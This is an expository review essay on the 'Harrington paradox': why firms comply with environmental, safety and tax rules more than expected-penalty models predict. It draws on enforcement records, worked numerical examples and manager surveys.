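# Why firms comply with regulation more than expected penalties predict

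## What the penalty model predicts, and what it leaves unexplained

Governments check only a small part of what firms do to comply with rules such as those on taxes, pollution and workplace safety. Rechtschaffen (2000), in *Competing Visions*, cites a 1998 audit which found that more than a third of New Mexico's major sources of air pollution had gone seven years without an inspection. Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that a firm breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. If so, such limited enforcement should lead to a lot of lawbreaking. Yet since the 1980s many of these economists have claimed that most firms seem to obey most of the time. Whether firms really do, and why, matters to anyone who writes rules that few inspectors will police, from tax codes and discharge permits to the newer rules for companies that train advanced AI.

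### Becker's model

The assumption goes back to the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the satisfaction from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery.

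Write Y for the income from an offence, f for the punishment expressed in money, p for the chance of conviction and U for utility. The expected utility of the offence is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A rise in either the chance of conviction, p, or the punishment, f, makes the offence less attractive. Which deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-averse person responds more to a 10 percent rise in f than to a 10 percent rise in p, and a risk-seeking person does the opposite. A risk-neutral person considers only the average outcome, so only the product of p and f matters.

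Simple models of regulation treat the firm as risk-neutral, and the formula then collapses into a comparison of two sums of money. In the benchmark that Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out, a firm complies if and only if the cost of complying is no greater than the chance of inspection times the fine. Agencies often find a violation and let it go with a warning, so it helps to split that chance in two:

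c ≤ p × q × F

Here c is the cost of compliance, p the chance that the agency detects a violation, q the chance that it fines a detected violation, and F the fine. The right-hand side is the expected penalty, and the whole rule is the penalty model.

An imaginary plant would have to spend $500,000 a year to meet its discharge permit. The regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation in any year, fines one detected violation in ten, and sets the fine at $50,000. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $1,500, so the plant saves $498,500 a year on average by breaking the law. Fining every detected violation would raise the expected penalty only to $15,000. Detecting every violation as well would raise it to $50,000, still a tenth of the cost of complying. At the original odds, the fine would have to exceed about $16.7 million ($500,000 divided by 0.03) to make compliance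 cheaper. Regulators can seldom impose a fine that large, because statutes and politics limit fines and, as Heyes points out, a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

Firms differ in c, and the model predicts that those whose costs are at or below the expected penalty will comply. With these numbers, the predicted compliance rate is the share of firms that can obey for $1,500 a year or less. The model also applies to the size of violations. Where the rule is a limit on emissions, Heyes shows that a firm that has decided to exceed the limit considers only how fast the expected penalty rises with each further unit. A flat $50,000 fine for any breach therefore gives such a firm no reason to keep the breach small.

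Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo (1972) applied this reasoning to income tax, in a model that Rablen regards as little more than a special case of Becker's. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare. Each hidden dollar saves t in tax but brings a penalty of s if the taxpayer is audited, which happens with probability p, so hiding the first dollar pays whenever p × s is less than t. With a tax rate of 30 percent and an audit chance of 2 percent, the penalty would have to reach $15 for every $1 hidden to make full honesty the better choice. Risk aversion limits how much a taxpayer hides but does not change this condition, because even a cautious person will take a small enough gamble at good odds. The model therefore has particular difficulty explaining why some people hide nothing. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, considers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences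 largely to explain that choice.

### Harrington's three observations

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published a mainly theoretical paper on how regulators should enforce pollution law. Later writers have quoted it mostly for three sentences about American practice, which *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) reproduces. Harrington wrote that regulators monitor most sources of pollution infrequently, and that in most states they rarely impose fines or other penalties even for the violations they discover. He added that sources are nonetheless "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time".

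The evidence behind these sentences came from American studies of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the words "thought to be" signal a belief about compliance rather than a measurement of it. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) gave the pattern its usual name, the Harrington paradox, and added the condition that the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance. The puzzle needs that condition because the penalty model already predicts that a firm will obey under a weak threat when compliance costs almost nothing.

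In his own solution, Harrington still assumed that firms weigh the cost of complying against the expected penalty, but he also assumed that regulators treat recent violators more strictly than other firms. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubt that there is much of a paradox.

Excess compliance is compliance above what the penalty model predicts for the inspections and fines that researchers observe. It differs from overcompliance, which is performing better than the law requires, for instance by discharging far less than a permit allows. Overcompliance can be purely self-interested. Heyes notes that if inspectors sometimes penalise innocent firms by mistake, a firm with low costs may find it worthwhile to stay well inside the limit as insurance.

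### Calculated, social and normative motives

Explanations of excess compliance usually distinguish three motives. A firm has a calculated motive when it complies to avoid costs. It has a social motive when it complies to keep the approval of others, such as neighbours, customers, fellow managers or inspectors. It has a normative motive when the people in charge think the rule is right, or think they should obey the law whatever the rule's merits. Legitimacy is the belief, among people bound by a rule, that they ought to obey the rule and the regulator, so it belongs with the normative motive. A manager may think a discharge limit is foolish and still keep to it because he or she believes the agency had the authority to set it and did so fairly.

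Becker left room for all this. In his equations the number of offences depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and a "portmanteau variable" that holds everything else, including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. More law-abidingness, produced by education for example, would lower the number of offences. The penalty model is what remains of Becker once that variable drops out, so evidence of conscience among managers would count against the penalty model and leave Becker's more general theory standing. (The general theory buys this safety cheaply. A variable that can hold anything rules out very little.)

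The OECD's *Economic Aspects of Environmental Compliance Assurance* (2005), the proceedings of a conference of economists and enforcement officials, reports broad agreement that economic and social explanations complement each other, since firms have several objectives and respond to several signals. At the conference, the Dutch environmental inspectorate presented a list of eleven factors behind compliance. Six concern monitoring and sanctions, and correspond roughly to p, q and F. The other five concern what the inspectorate called spontaneous compliance, and include acceptance of the rule, a habit of obedience and knowing that the rule exists.

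Officials' beliefs about why firms comply have shaped a good deal of policy. Rechtschaffen describes a dispute in the 1990s between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which favoured deterrence, and many American states, which held that firms generally want to comply and that punishment makes them resentful. The states offered more advice and carried out fewer inspections. According to very rough EPA data, state inspections under the main hazardous-waste law fell by half between 1996 and 1998. Cuts of that size would do little harm if firms had been complying out of goodwill, but would reduce compliance if they had been complying partly out of fear of inspection.

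Reputation is the motive that observers most easily misclassify, because it can be social or calculated. Rechtschaffen's account of the deterrence model already counts damage to a firm's reputation among the costs of violation, along with lawsuits, legal expenses and closer scrutiny afterwards. A loss of business, finance or staff after exposure is a reputational penalty. If the imaginary plant's customers heard of every violation the regulator detected, and the chance of detection were 30 percent, a loss of about $1.66 million in business would be enough to make compliance the less expensive choice, even if the plant had no moral motive and the fine added almost nothing. If customers heard only about violations that ended in a fine, the loss would have to be ten times as large. An economist who counted only the fines would see a plant spending $500,000 to avoid an expected fine of $1,500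 and might well attribute the difference to good character.

Reputation becomes a social motive when a manager cares about the neighbours' contempt even though it won't affect sales. In principle, one can tell the motives apart by asking what the firm would do if exposure cost it no money, and what it would do if nobody could find out. Real firms rarely face either situation in a pure form.

### The trouble with measuring a remainder

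Researchers don't observe excess compliance directly, so they estimate how much firms comply, subtract what the penalty model predicts, and study the difference. Any error in either number carries into it.

Errors in measured compliance mostly make firms look more compliant than they are. Heyes warns that agencies almost always label a source "compliant" unless they have shown it to be in violation. He cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which estimated that only 3 percent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Measured compliance also depends on whether one counts the sources that violate, the time they spend in violation, or their excess emissions. An early White House study, which Heyes also cites, estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources violated their air pollution limits, but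 that sources were in violation 11 percent of the time and excess emissions came to 10 percent of the standards.

Rules can also let regulated parties keep violations off the record. *Next Generation Compliance* (2022) describes how this happened with American drinking water, where many suppliers are towns rather than companies. Under an older rule on coliform bacteria, a larger water system was in violation if more than 5 percent of a month's samples tested positive, but in many states it could take as many extra samples as it liked. A system with three positives among 40 samples (7.5 percent) could comply by adding 20 clean ones, which brought the rate down to 5 percent. One researcher estimated that extra sampling hid almost a third of what would otherwise have been violations in Massachusetts. Systems that skipped the tests faced milder consequences than systems that reported contamination.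 States also failed to pass on many of the violations they knew about. An EPA review found that they had reported to the agency only about 8 percent of health-based violations of the lead rule. EPA's data for the end of 2016 showed about 10 percent of systems violating that rule. The review predates those data, so the 10 percent can't simply be scaled up, but the true share was very likely higher.

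Predicted compliance is no more certain. Nyborg and Telle observe that a paradox exists only if compliance costs exceed the expected penalty, and that reliable data on firms' costs are generally hard to obtain. Costs also fall once a firm has bought treatment equipment, which is expensive to buy but often cheap to run. If only $10,000 of the imaginary plant's $500,000 is running cost, the gap between cost and expected penalty that conscience or reputation has to explain shrinks from $498,500 to $8,500. Deterrence also depends on the risk that managers perceive. A manager who wrongly thinks that inspectors catch every violation will comply purely to avoid penalties, but this will appear in the statistics as excess compliance.

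Some corrections to the penalty model make compliance harder to explain. Heyes reviews models in which firms spend money on making violations harder to find, or on lawyers who reduce the fine afterwards. Where firms do this, the true expected penalty is lower than the official figures imply.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Enforcement records provide the rates of inspection and fining, which are most of the data needed to calculate the expected penalty. However, they cover only violations that someone found and recorded, and they contain almost nothing about motives. Surveys cover motives and the risks that managers perceive, but they rely on people who have reason to flatter themselves. Comparisons of similar plants under the same law can link better performance to a watchful community or a committed manager, though plants that differ in one respect tend to differ in others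 that the researcher has not measured.

Field experiments come closest to establishing cause, because a tax office or regulator sends a letter or an inspector to randomly chosen firms and leaves others alone. But they show only the effect of that letter or visit on firms that already live under a working enforcement system. Researchers can estimate the reputational penalty from the fall in a company's share price after a violation is exposed, which no other method does well. This works only for listed companies whose violations came to light, and managers may never have had that figure in mind.

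The remaining evidence shows more directly how firms make decisions. Researchers who gain access to a firm can watch a legal duty lead to a budget line or a refused order, but firms with something to hide have little reason to let them in. Offenders can explain how they came to break a rule they accepted, but they usually do so after the fact and often in their own defence. Official investigators reconstruct violations in great detail from documents and testimony. Their reports can explain why a motive to comply failed to prevent a violation, but because they start from cases in which something went wrong, they can't show how often such motives work.

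## Enforcement records: how much of the puzzle survives a closer count

The penalty model treats each inspection as independent of the firm's past record. In practice, regulators deal with the same plants for decades and keep files on them, so a violation can harm a firm beyond the fine itself. Several economists have tried to explain high compliance by these repeated dealings alone. Any compliance they can explain this way does not have to be attributed to reputation or conscience.

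### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's answer to his own puzzle, the agency sorts firms by their record. Firms in the ordinary group face few inspections, and an inspector who finds a violation moves the firm to a watched group instead of fining it. Watched firms face frequent inspections and heavy fines, and they can return to the ordinary group only by passing an inspection.

A numerical example can illustrate the algebra in Friesen (2001), *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. Suppose that compliance costs every firm $100 a period. Firms in the ordinary group have a 10 percent chance of inspection and pay no fine. Watched firms have a 50 percent chance of inspection and pay $150 if the inspector finds a violation, so their expected fine for violating is $75. A watched firm that passes an inspection has a 50 percent chance of release. Since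 it is inspected only half the time, a watched firm that complies has a 25 percent chance of release in any period. Firms count a dollar of next period's costs as 95 cents today.

On the penalty model no firm should ever comply, because $100 is more than $75 and certainly more than nothing. Now take a firm that violates while it is in the ordinary group and complies while it is in the watched one. Let A be the present value of all its future costs if it starts in the ordinary group, and B the same sum if it starts in the watched group:

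A = 0.95 × (0.9 × A + 0.1 × B)

B = 100 + 0.95 × (0.25 × A + 0.75 × B)

Solving the two equations gives an A of about $497 and a B of about $758. A watched firm that kept violating would stay in the watched group and pay an average of $75 a period forever. Those payments have a present value of $1,500 (75 divided by 0.05), about twice what compliance costs. Looking at a single period gives the same result. Complying costs a watched firm $25 more than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a 25 percent chance of moving to a group where its future costs are $261 lower. That chance is worth about $62 after discounting.

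Firms in the ordinary group, by contrast, violate the regulation because a violation saves $100 and carries a 10 percent chance of demotion, which costs the firm only about $25 in present value.

Each period, 10 percent of ordinary firms move into the watched group and 25 percent of watched firms leave it. These flows balance when two in seven firms are watched, so about 29 percent of firms comply at any time. Nobody pays a fine, because firms violate only in the ordinary group, where violations carry no fine. An economist who looked up the fines might therefore attribute all of this compliance to goodwill. The agency inspects about 21 percent of firms each period. If it spread those inspections evenly and fined every violator it found $150, the expected fine would be $32 and no firm would comply.

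At these inspection rates, a watched firm will comply to avoid staying under watch even if compliance costs up to about $198, which is more than the maximum fine of $150. Harrington's scheme therefore gets some compliance from firms that would always violate if the agency caught and fined every violation.

Still, 29 percent is far from near-universal compliance. The agency could keep firms under watch for longer by releasing fewer of those that pass inspection, but this also weakens their reason to comply. At the inspection rates in the example, compliance can reach only about 66 percent, with about one in ten clean inspections leading to release. If the agency released any fewer, watched firms would prefer to pay the fines. Lower compliance costs don't help either, because violations in the ordinary group cost nothing, so a firm that could comply for $5 would still violate there.

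Friesen shows that the limit is general. A firm that plans to comply in both groups would never pay a fine in the watched group, so being moved there is no threat. The agency can get full compliance only if the expected fine in the ordinary group is at least as large as the cost of complying, in which case it doesn't need two groups. Friesen's improved scheme moves firms into the watched group at random and releases them only after a clean inspection. It needs fewer inspections, but it also becomes unworkable when the agency wants a high compliance rate.

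Two later papers weaken the model further. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two inspection groups, as in Harrington's model. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to people's limited ability to find the best strategy.

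### Tolerance as a bargain

Heyes and Rickman, who named the paradox, proposed a mechanism that works across rules instead of over time. An agency usually enforces several rules against the same firm, and it can overlook violations of one in return for compliance with another, which they called regulatory dealing. In Heyes's example, obeying each of two rules costs a firm 15, and the largest fine for breaking each is 10. If the agency fined every violation, the firm would break both rules and pay 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm can spend 15 and pay no fines. It then obeys one rule instead of neither, and again the records contain no penalties.

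The bargain reduces compliance among firms whose costs are low. A firm that could obey each rule for 8 would have obeyed both under full enforcement, but with the deal it obeys only one. Agencies rarely know a firm's costs, so they can't reserve the offer for firms that would otherwise obey neither rule. Heyes also points out that lawsuits by private citizens could reduce compliance under either Harrington's scheme or regulatory dealing, because both reward firms with leniency and a campaign group that sues anyway takes that reward away.

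A model by Livernois and McKenna, which Heyes also describes, starts from the fact that many firms must report their own violations. When treatment equipment fails, a firm that faces a heavy fine for admitting it keeps quiet and leaves the equipment off, but a firm that faces a light fine reports the failure and has to repair it. Low fines can therefore lead to high compliance.

Under these models, a regulator that forgives violations in exchange for something can leave the same enforcement record as one that has given up. In Connecticut, one of the states in Harrington's survey of the evidence, regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The penalties averaged $221, which is less than $6 for each known violation. To tell which kind of regulator produced these figures, one has to know what happened to the firms that kept violating.

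### What Norwegian inspectors found

Nyborg and Telle had data that come close to answering this. They used the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority's records of inspections of 794 firms with pollution permits between 1992 and 2002, along with annual self-reports from 304 of the riskier firms. At first sight, Norway resembles the United States as Harrington described it. The authority inspected the self-reporting firms once every 27 months on average, considered prosecution after only about 3 percent of all inspections, and rarely found severe violations that lasted.

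The resemblance fades once one separates violations by seriousness. From 1997, when the authority began to record violations directly, inspectors found at least one in about 79 percent of inspections. Of the firms they visited between 1997 and 2002, 93 percent had at least one violation on file. Inspectors found major violations in 12 percent of inspections, and at 21 percent of firms. The firms' own reports gave a similar picture, with violations in 57 percent and serious ones in 14 percent. In the plain sense of the words, then, most of these Norwegian firms did not comply. (The figures need some discounting. Inspectors visit suspected firms more often, and many of the violations concerned internal routines, such as a missing audit procedure, and not a discharge over the limit.)

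The authority first sent a warning letter with a deadline, and it normally took no further action if the firm documented that it had corrected the violation. A firm that ignored the letter could face daily or one-off administrative fines, the loss of its permit, or a formal accusation. Nearly every firm that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. In 2001 a manufacturing plant accepted a fine of more than half a million euros for releasing mercury into a fjord. A few years earlier, a man went to prison for 120 days for pouring a harmful liquid into a river.

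Norway also had something like Harrington's watched group. When an inspector recommended closer attention, the next visit came about 240 days sooner than it otherwise would have. Firms paid for their own inspections, at up to about 25,000 euros each, so closer attention was itself costly.

Firms generally corrected serious problems. Among those recommended for closer attention or prosecution after an inspection, 76 percent were rated normal or better at the next visit, and only one firm was considered for prosecution twice in a row. Nyborg and Telle conclude that violations are common where the threat of a penalty is weak and uncommon where it is strong, roughly as the penalty model predicts.

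They also argue that detection can be likely even when inspections are rare, as it is for wages that an employer reports to the tax office. Norwegian inspectors mostly checked equipment, maintenance and procedures, sometimes over several days, and a manager would struggle to hide years of neglect from them. A visit every two years would almost certainly miss someone who spends five minutes a month tipping waste into a river, however.

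The Norwegian figures are consistent with deterrence but do not quite demonstrate it. Nyborg and Telle had no data on compliance costs and assumed that they were large enough to matter. A serious violation that began as an accident would also often have ended by the next visit, whether or not anyone feared prosecution. The self-reports fit this explanation fairly well. A firm that reported a serious violation one year was about as likely to report one the next year (13 percent) as firms in general were (14 percent). In the published version of the paper, from 2006, Nyborg and Telle regard unexpectedly high compliance as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

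### Inspections of American workplaces

In workplace safety, compliance does not simply rise and fall with the amount of inspection. In *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?*, Weil (1996) examined whether individual workplaces met specific safety and health standards, and concluded that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had large effects on their behaviour despite its limited resources, which have long given the agency a reputation for being ineffective.

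Construction gave nearly the opposite result. In *Assessing OSHA Performance*, Weil followed construction firms between 1987 and 1993. They had a high chance of an inspection every year, yet inspections improved their compliance only modestly. The penalty model predicts a bigger response where inspectors come often. One possible reason for the modest effect is that a firm that expects inspectors every year learns little from another visit. Weil's broader criticism is that enforcement focused on large, high-profile companies, which are often not the main source of the problem.

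The construction study found that the standards inspectors cited most often did not correspond to the main causes of death and injury on building sites. This weakens the case for using compliance as a measure of safety, because a contractor could improve its record considerably without making its workers much safer.

### Fines at other people's mills

The best evidence that a few fines can influence many firms comes from American paper mills. In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) followed 251 large mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004, with a gap in 1997. The mills' water pollution averaged 38 percent of the permitted level for biochemical oxygen demand (the oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes) and 31 percent for total suspended solids. In a typical month, only about 1 percent of mills broke a limit.

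Fines were rare and mostly small. States imposed 39 over the whole period for breaches of these limits, with a median of $9,000. The mills accumulated about 590 combined months of violation, so they received roughly one fine for every 15 months in violation and were fined an average of about $2,150 per month in violation. These modern and much better data seem to fit Harrington's description.

Shimshack and Ward measured how a mill's discharges changed in the year after the state fined a different mill. They compared each mill with its own usual level and controlled for seasons, national year-to-year changes and the mill's own trend. Discharges fell by about 2.4 percentage points of the permitted level, or about 6 percent for oxygen demand and 8 percent for suspended solids. The effect disappeared when they reassigned the fines to mills at random, which makes a nationwide coincidence unlikely.

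Mills already well within the limit also cut their pollution after a fine elsewhere in the state. The 25th percentile of oxygen-demand readings, which was 17 percent of the limit, fell by 2.6 percentage points. The simplest version of the penalty model can't explain this, because a mill that far below the limit faces no penalty.

Even a mill that usually discharges well below its limit has reason to fear a fine, because it doesn't fully control what it discharges. Most mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, which respond to temperature, acidity and the weather, and equipment breaks down. About half of the violations for oxygen demand came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half of the limit. A wide margin protects a mill in a bad month, and that protection seems more valuable after a neighbouring mill is fined. The same process treats both pollutants, so a mill that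 worries about one will usually reduce both.

Some overcompliance is therefore calculated, but it is unclear how much. A reduction of 2.4 points is small beside the 60 or 70 points that separate the average mill from its limit, and Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain why average discharges stay so low. It is also hard to attribute the low discharges to equipment that costs almost nothing to run once bought. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier work by McClelland and Horowitz, who tested whether further reductions were practically free for mills and rejected the idea.

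All of these findings depend on the mills' own reports. Employees who falsify reports can go to prison, a far more severe penalty than the law threatens for pollution, and that may explain much of the honest reporting. Shimshack and Ward also checked whether mills reported different discharges when inspectors were taking samples, and found no sign that they did. But this check would not catch a mill that ran its treatment plant properly only during inspections and reported the same low figures for the rest of the year.

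### Whether breaking the Clean Air Act pays

Sometimes a firm stays off the list of violators by arguing that a rule does not apply to it. From 2005, ASARCO claimed that its copper smelter in Arizona was a "minor source" of hazardous air pollutants, which would have exempted it from a new federal standard. An EPA investigation in 2011 found that the smelter had violated the standard continuously since 2005. In the 2015 settlement, ASARCO agreed to spend an estimated $150 million to comply, pay a $4.5 million penalty, and put $9 million into local projects such as paving a road.

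Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* (2023) calculated whether ASARCO had a net gain, using the EPA's own method, which measures what a firm gains by delaying spending on compliance. Suppose a plant should have installed equipment in 2000 but did so in 2010, for $1 million. Because construction prices rose, the equipment would have cost about $708,000 in 2000. But to have $1 million in 2010, the firm needed to invest only about $426,000 in 2000 at its normal rate of return. It therefore gained $282,000 in 2000, which would grow to about $662,000 by 2010 at the same rate. EPA policy is that a penalty should at least remove this gain.

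Atkinson counted only the delay between 2011 and 2015 and estimated that ASARCO gained $32.6 million, or $19.1 million after the penalty and the local projects. The gain may have been as high as $185 million if calculated with the final bill and from the true start of the violation to 2019, when the smelter finally complied. The law would have allowed a penalty of about $139 million at the time of the settlement.

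Atkinson then repeated the cautious version of the calculation for 845 federal civil cases against factories, power stations and other fixed sources. In 36 percent of them the violation was profitable even after the penalty. Large violators usually made money, while small ones usually lost it because their penalties were often many times their gains. In the quarter of cases where compliance was most expensive, the typical gain was 6.3 times the penalty. Altogether the firms paid $961 million and gained $4.15 billion. The EPA could legally have asked for more in every case where the firm profited. Atkinson thinks the most likely reason it didn't is that officials with limited resources preferred a quick clean-up to a long fight over money.

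These results are hard to reconcile with the Norwegian explanation. Nyborg and Telle could argue that a lenient regulator keeps serious violations down because firms that persist face harsh punishment. In the American cases, enforcement had reached its last stage, a Department of Justice lawsuit, and the biggest violators still tended to profit. If managers of large American plants knew this, fear of federal fines can't have been why the compliant plants complied.

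We can't tell from Atkinson's figures how many large plants complied, because the data cover only firms that the government caught and took to court. The figures also suggest that firms gain less by violating than the price of the equipment implies. A firm that expects to be caught eventually must still plan to buy the equipment, so it saves only the value of the delay, which in these cases was about 15 percent of the cost of compliance. A fairly modest fear of something other than the fine could outweigh a gain of that size.

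The same study shows why counting firms can mislead. The profitable cases made up about a third of the total but accounted for 89 percent of the reduction in sulphur dioxide that officials expected from the settlements. A rule may fail even when nine in ten firms obey it, if the remaining firms produce most of the pollution.

### How much is left

None of these studies has all three figures needed for the same firms: what compliance costs them, what they expect to lose by violating, and how often they comply. So no one can state excess compliance as a percentage. The early American evidence is no substitute. Nyborg and Telle note that several of the studies behind the supposed paradox, including one of Harrington's own sources, contain evidence of widespread violations.

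Norwegian firms broke minor rules freely, so there is little compliance to explain there. The threat of prosecution after a warning can explain much of why firms avoid serious and lasting violations, without any appeal to norms. The clearest case that penalties don't fully explain is the American paper mills, which kept their discharges below half the permitted level even though fines averaged about $2,000 per month of violation. The mills kept part of that margin for fear that a bad month would put them over the limit. Large plants that met expensive air-pollution rules when delay would have been more profitable may be another case, but nobody has counted them.

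On this evidence, excess compliance is real but much narrower than usually claimed. It is most plausible at large, conspicuous plants, where compliance costs are high and legal penalties are proportionally smallest. Neighbours, customers and investors are also most likely to hear about violations at these plants, so firms may comply there as much out of self-interest as out of conscience.

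## Surveys: what managers and farmers say makes them comply

Researchers can't tell from enforcement records why a firm complies, so they have also asked the people in charge. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) surveyed Danish farmers about their compliance with environmental rules. They compared calculated, social and normative motives, and considered whether farmers knew the rules and were able to follow them. Normative and social motives increased compliance as much as calculated ones did. If that is right, the penalty model omits motives that matter as much as calculated ones.

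Awareness of the rules was also critical to compliance. A farmer who doesn't know about a rule can't fear the penalty for breaking it or feel obliged to obey it, so some violations have nothing to do with motive. But *Information, interests, and environmental regulation*, another study of Danish farmers, found that information had only a limited influence on compliance.

Inspectors' behavior also affected compliance. A formal approach helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire. Winter and May took this as evidence against the common view that sticking strictly to the rules does harm and flexibility works better. However, May and Winter (1999), in *Håndhævelse og efterlevelse af regulering*, had found that the choices of Danish enforcement agencies affected compliance more than individual inspectors' styles did.

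These surveys can overstate how much conscience affects compliance. A farmer who wants to make a good impression may exaggerate both his compliance and his respect for the law, and the two answers will then be correlated even if neither compliance nor respect affects the other. Or he may comply for another reason, such as fear of a fine, and come to believe in the rule afterwards. Tax offices that send moral appeals to randomly chosen firms avoid this second problem, because the appeal comes before the behaviour.

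### A direct test of expected penalties

Australian nursing homes provided a better test, because inspectors had rated their compliance. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) reported on interviews with the chief executives of 410 homes. Teams of at least two inspectors had spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home, checking it against 31 federal standards on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. The average home scored 26 out of 31. When the researchers sent their own nurses to rate homes alongside the inspectors, the two sets of ratings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

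The penalty model ought to work well here because the director of nursing ran the home and usually had the final say. The homes averaged about 40 employees, and most had no middle managers.

Braithwaite and Makkai asked directors to consider a home that continually failed six standards. Directors estimated how likely the government was to discover the failures, how likely each sanction was if the home did not fix them within a year, and how bad each sanction would be. On average, they put the chance that the federal government would discover the failures at 76 percent and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42 percent. The median director considered that loss five times as bad as losing funding for new residents. Multiplying these figures (0.76 × 0.42 × 5) gives about 1.6, so a director with these typical answers would consider this threat alone worse than the certain loss of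 funding for new residents.

Braithwaite and Makkai added up such products for five federal and state sanctions. The total had almost no relationship with compliance. Its standardized coefficient was 0.05 for the inspectors' ratings and 0.06 for the directors' own ratings, and neither differed significantly from zero. (A standardized coefficient of 0.05 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the expected penalty goes with a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in compliance.)

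The only sign of deterrence involved state governments, which kept some older powers over the homes. Directors who thought the state more likely to detect violations ran homes that inspectors rated slightly higher, with a coefficient of 0.11 or 0.14 depending on which sanction the model included. At 0.14, a one-standard-deviation rise in the perceived chance of detection went with a rating about two-thirds of a point higher on the 31-point scale. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the model included every sanction.

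Braithwaite and Makkai then checked whether the penalty model might still work for directors who owned their homes, homes run for profit, unemotional directors, or directors who did not much believe in the standards. None of these groups responded more to expected penalties. Splitting the standards by the cost of meeting them gave 174 more tests for a deterrent effect, excluding state detection, and five were statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about nine significant results.

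These findings don't show that penalties had no effect. Fieldwork suggested that directors overestimated the chances of detection and punishment. If nearly everyone believes that serious neglect will bring ruin, nearly everyone may comply partly from fear, and differences in how strongly they believe it may matter little. Braithwaite and Makkai checked whether the effect of fear levelled off as the threat grew and found that it did not. But their data can't show what directors would have done if they had all thought punishment unlikely. A minority also told the interviewers that they were guessing at the probabilities, and guesses weaken any correlation with compliance.

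### News of other firms' penalties

Penalties can deter firms that have never paid one only if managers hear about them. To find out whether they do, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000 and telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and places (*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, 2005). In one case, a vice-president at a Denver electroplating firm received a 12-month jail sentence for letting metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years.

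Only 42 percent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. Most (89 percent) could recall at least one fine against another company, but the median respondent could recall only eight anywhere in the United States in the previous year or two. Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. When interviewers described the EPA's case and asked how large the fine might be, 68 percent of those who offered a figure underestimated it by roughly a factor of ten.

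Even so, 63 percent said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third had changed equipment. According to deterrence theory, such news leads managers to act by making them think punishment is more likely. Thornton and colleagues found that managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted. Each case described, up to two, multiplied the odds by about 2.7. But managers who thought detection and a fine were more likely, or who expected larger fines, were no more likely to have acted.

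Thornton and colleagues suggest that the news mainly reminded firms that already meant to comply to check for lapses. It may also have reassured them that competitors who saved money by cheating would get caught. About 85 percent of respondents thought the actual punishment in their industry's case was reasonable, and most of the rest thought it too lenient. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, similarly estimated that 20 percent of the public would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as the 5 percent were caught and punished.

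If Bowles was right, compliance out of fear can't be neatly separated from compliance out of duty, because firms that had complied without being threatened would eventually stop if the regulator no longer punished cheats. Shimshack and Ward found that American paper mills cut their discharges after the state fined another mill. Reminders may also explain some of this effect, since a manager could read about the fine and have the treatment plant checked without becoming more afraid of being fined.

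The evidence for reminders is indirect, though. Respondents reported whether their firms had ever acted but gave only their current view of the risk, so the survey would miss a fright that had since worn off. They also rated the risk to an imaginary violator, which a law-abiding manager may not apply to his or her own plant. And a manager who bought new equipment because of a fine elsewhere is more likely to remember the fine. Thornton and colleagues doubt that firms exaggerated their responses, because the most common one was merely a review, but a review is also the easiest response to claim.

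### Mixed motives

Most firms that answer surveys report several motives at once. *Symmetric and asymmetric motivations for compliance and violation*, by Yan, van der Heijden and van Rooij, summarises a study by Nielsen and Parker (2012) that sorted Australian firms into three types by their economic, social and normative motives. "Social citizens" wanted to comply and also pursued their economic and social interests. "Good citizens" were similar but gave less weight to social motives and agreed less with the law's aims. "Dissenters" resembled the social citizens except that they disagreed with the law's aims.

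None of these types is the "amoral calculator", an older name for a firm that complies only when compliance is profitable. Such firms may be rare, or they may avoid describing themselves that way to researchers. American home builders also gave a socially acceptable answer in a 2004 survey by Peter May, which Thornton and colleagues cite. They ranked their duty to follow the building code as much more important than fear of fines.

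Yan and colleagues tried to get franker answers by talking at length with 101 vegetable farmers in Hunan, China, and mixing sensitive questions with harmless ones about farming. They also interviewed 31 local experts to check what the farmers told them. Thirteen percent of the farmers admitted using forbidden pesticides, and 59 percent admitted breaking the rule on how long to wait between spraying and harvesting.

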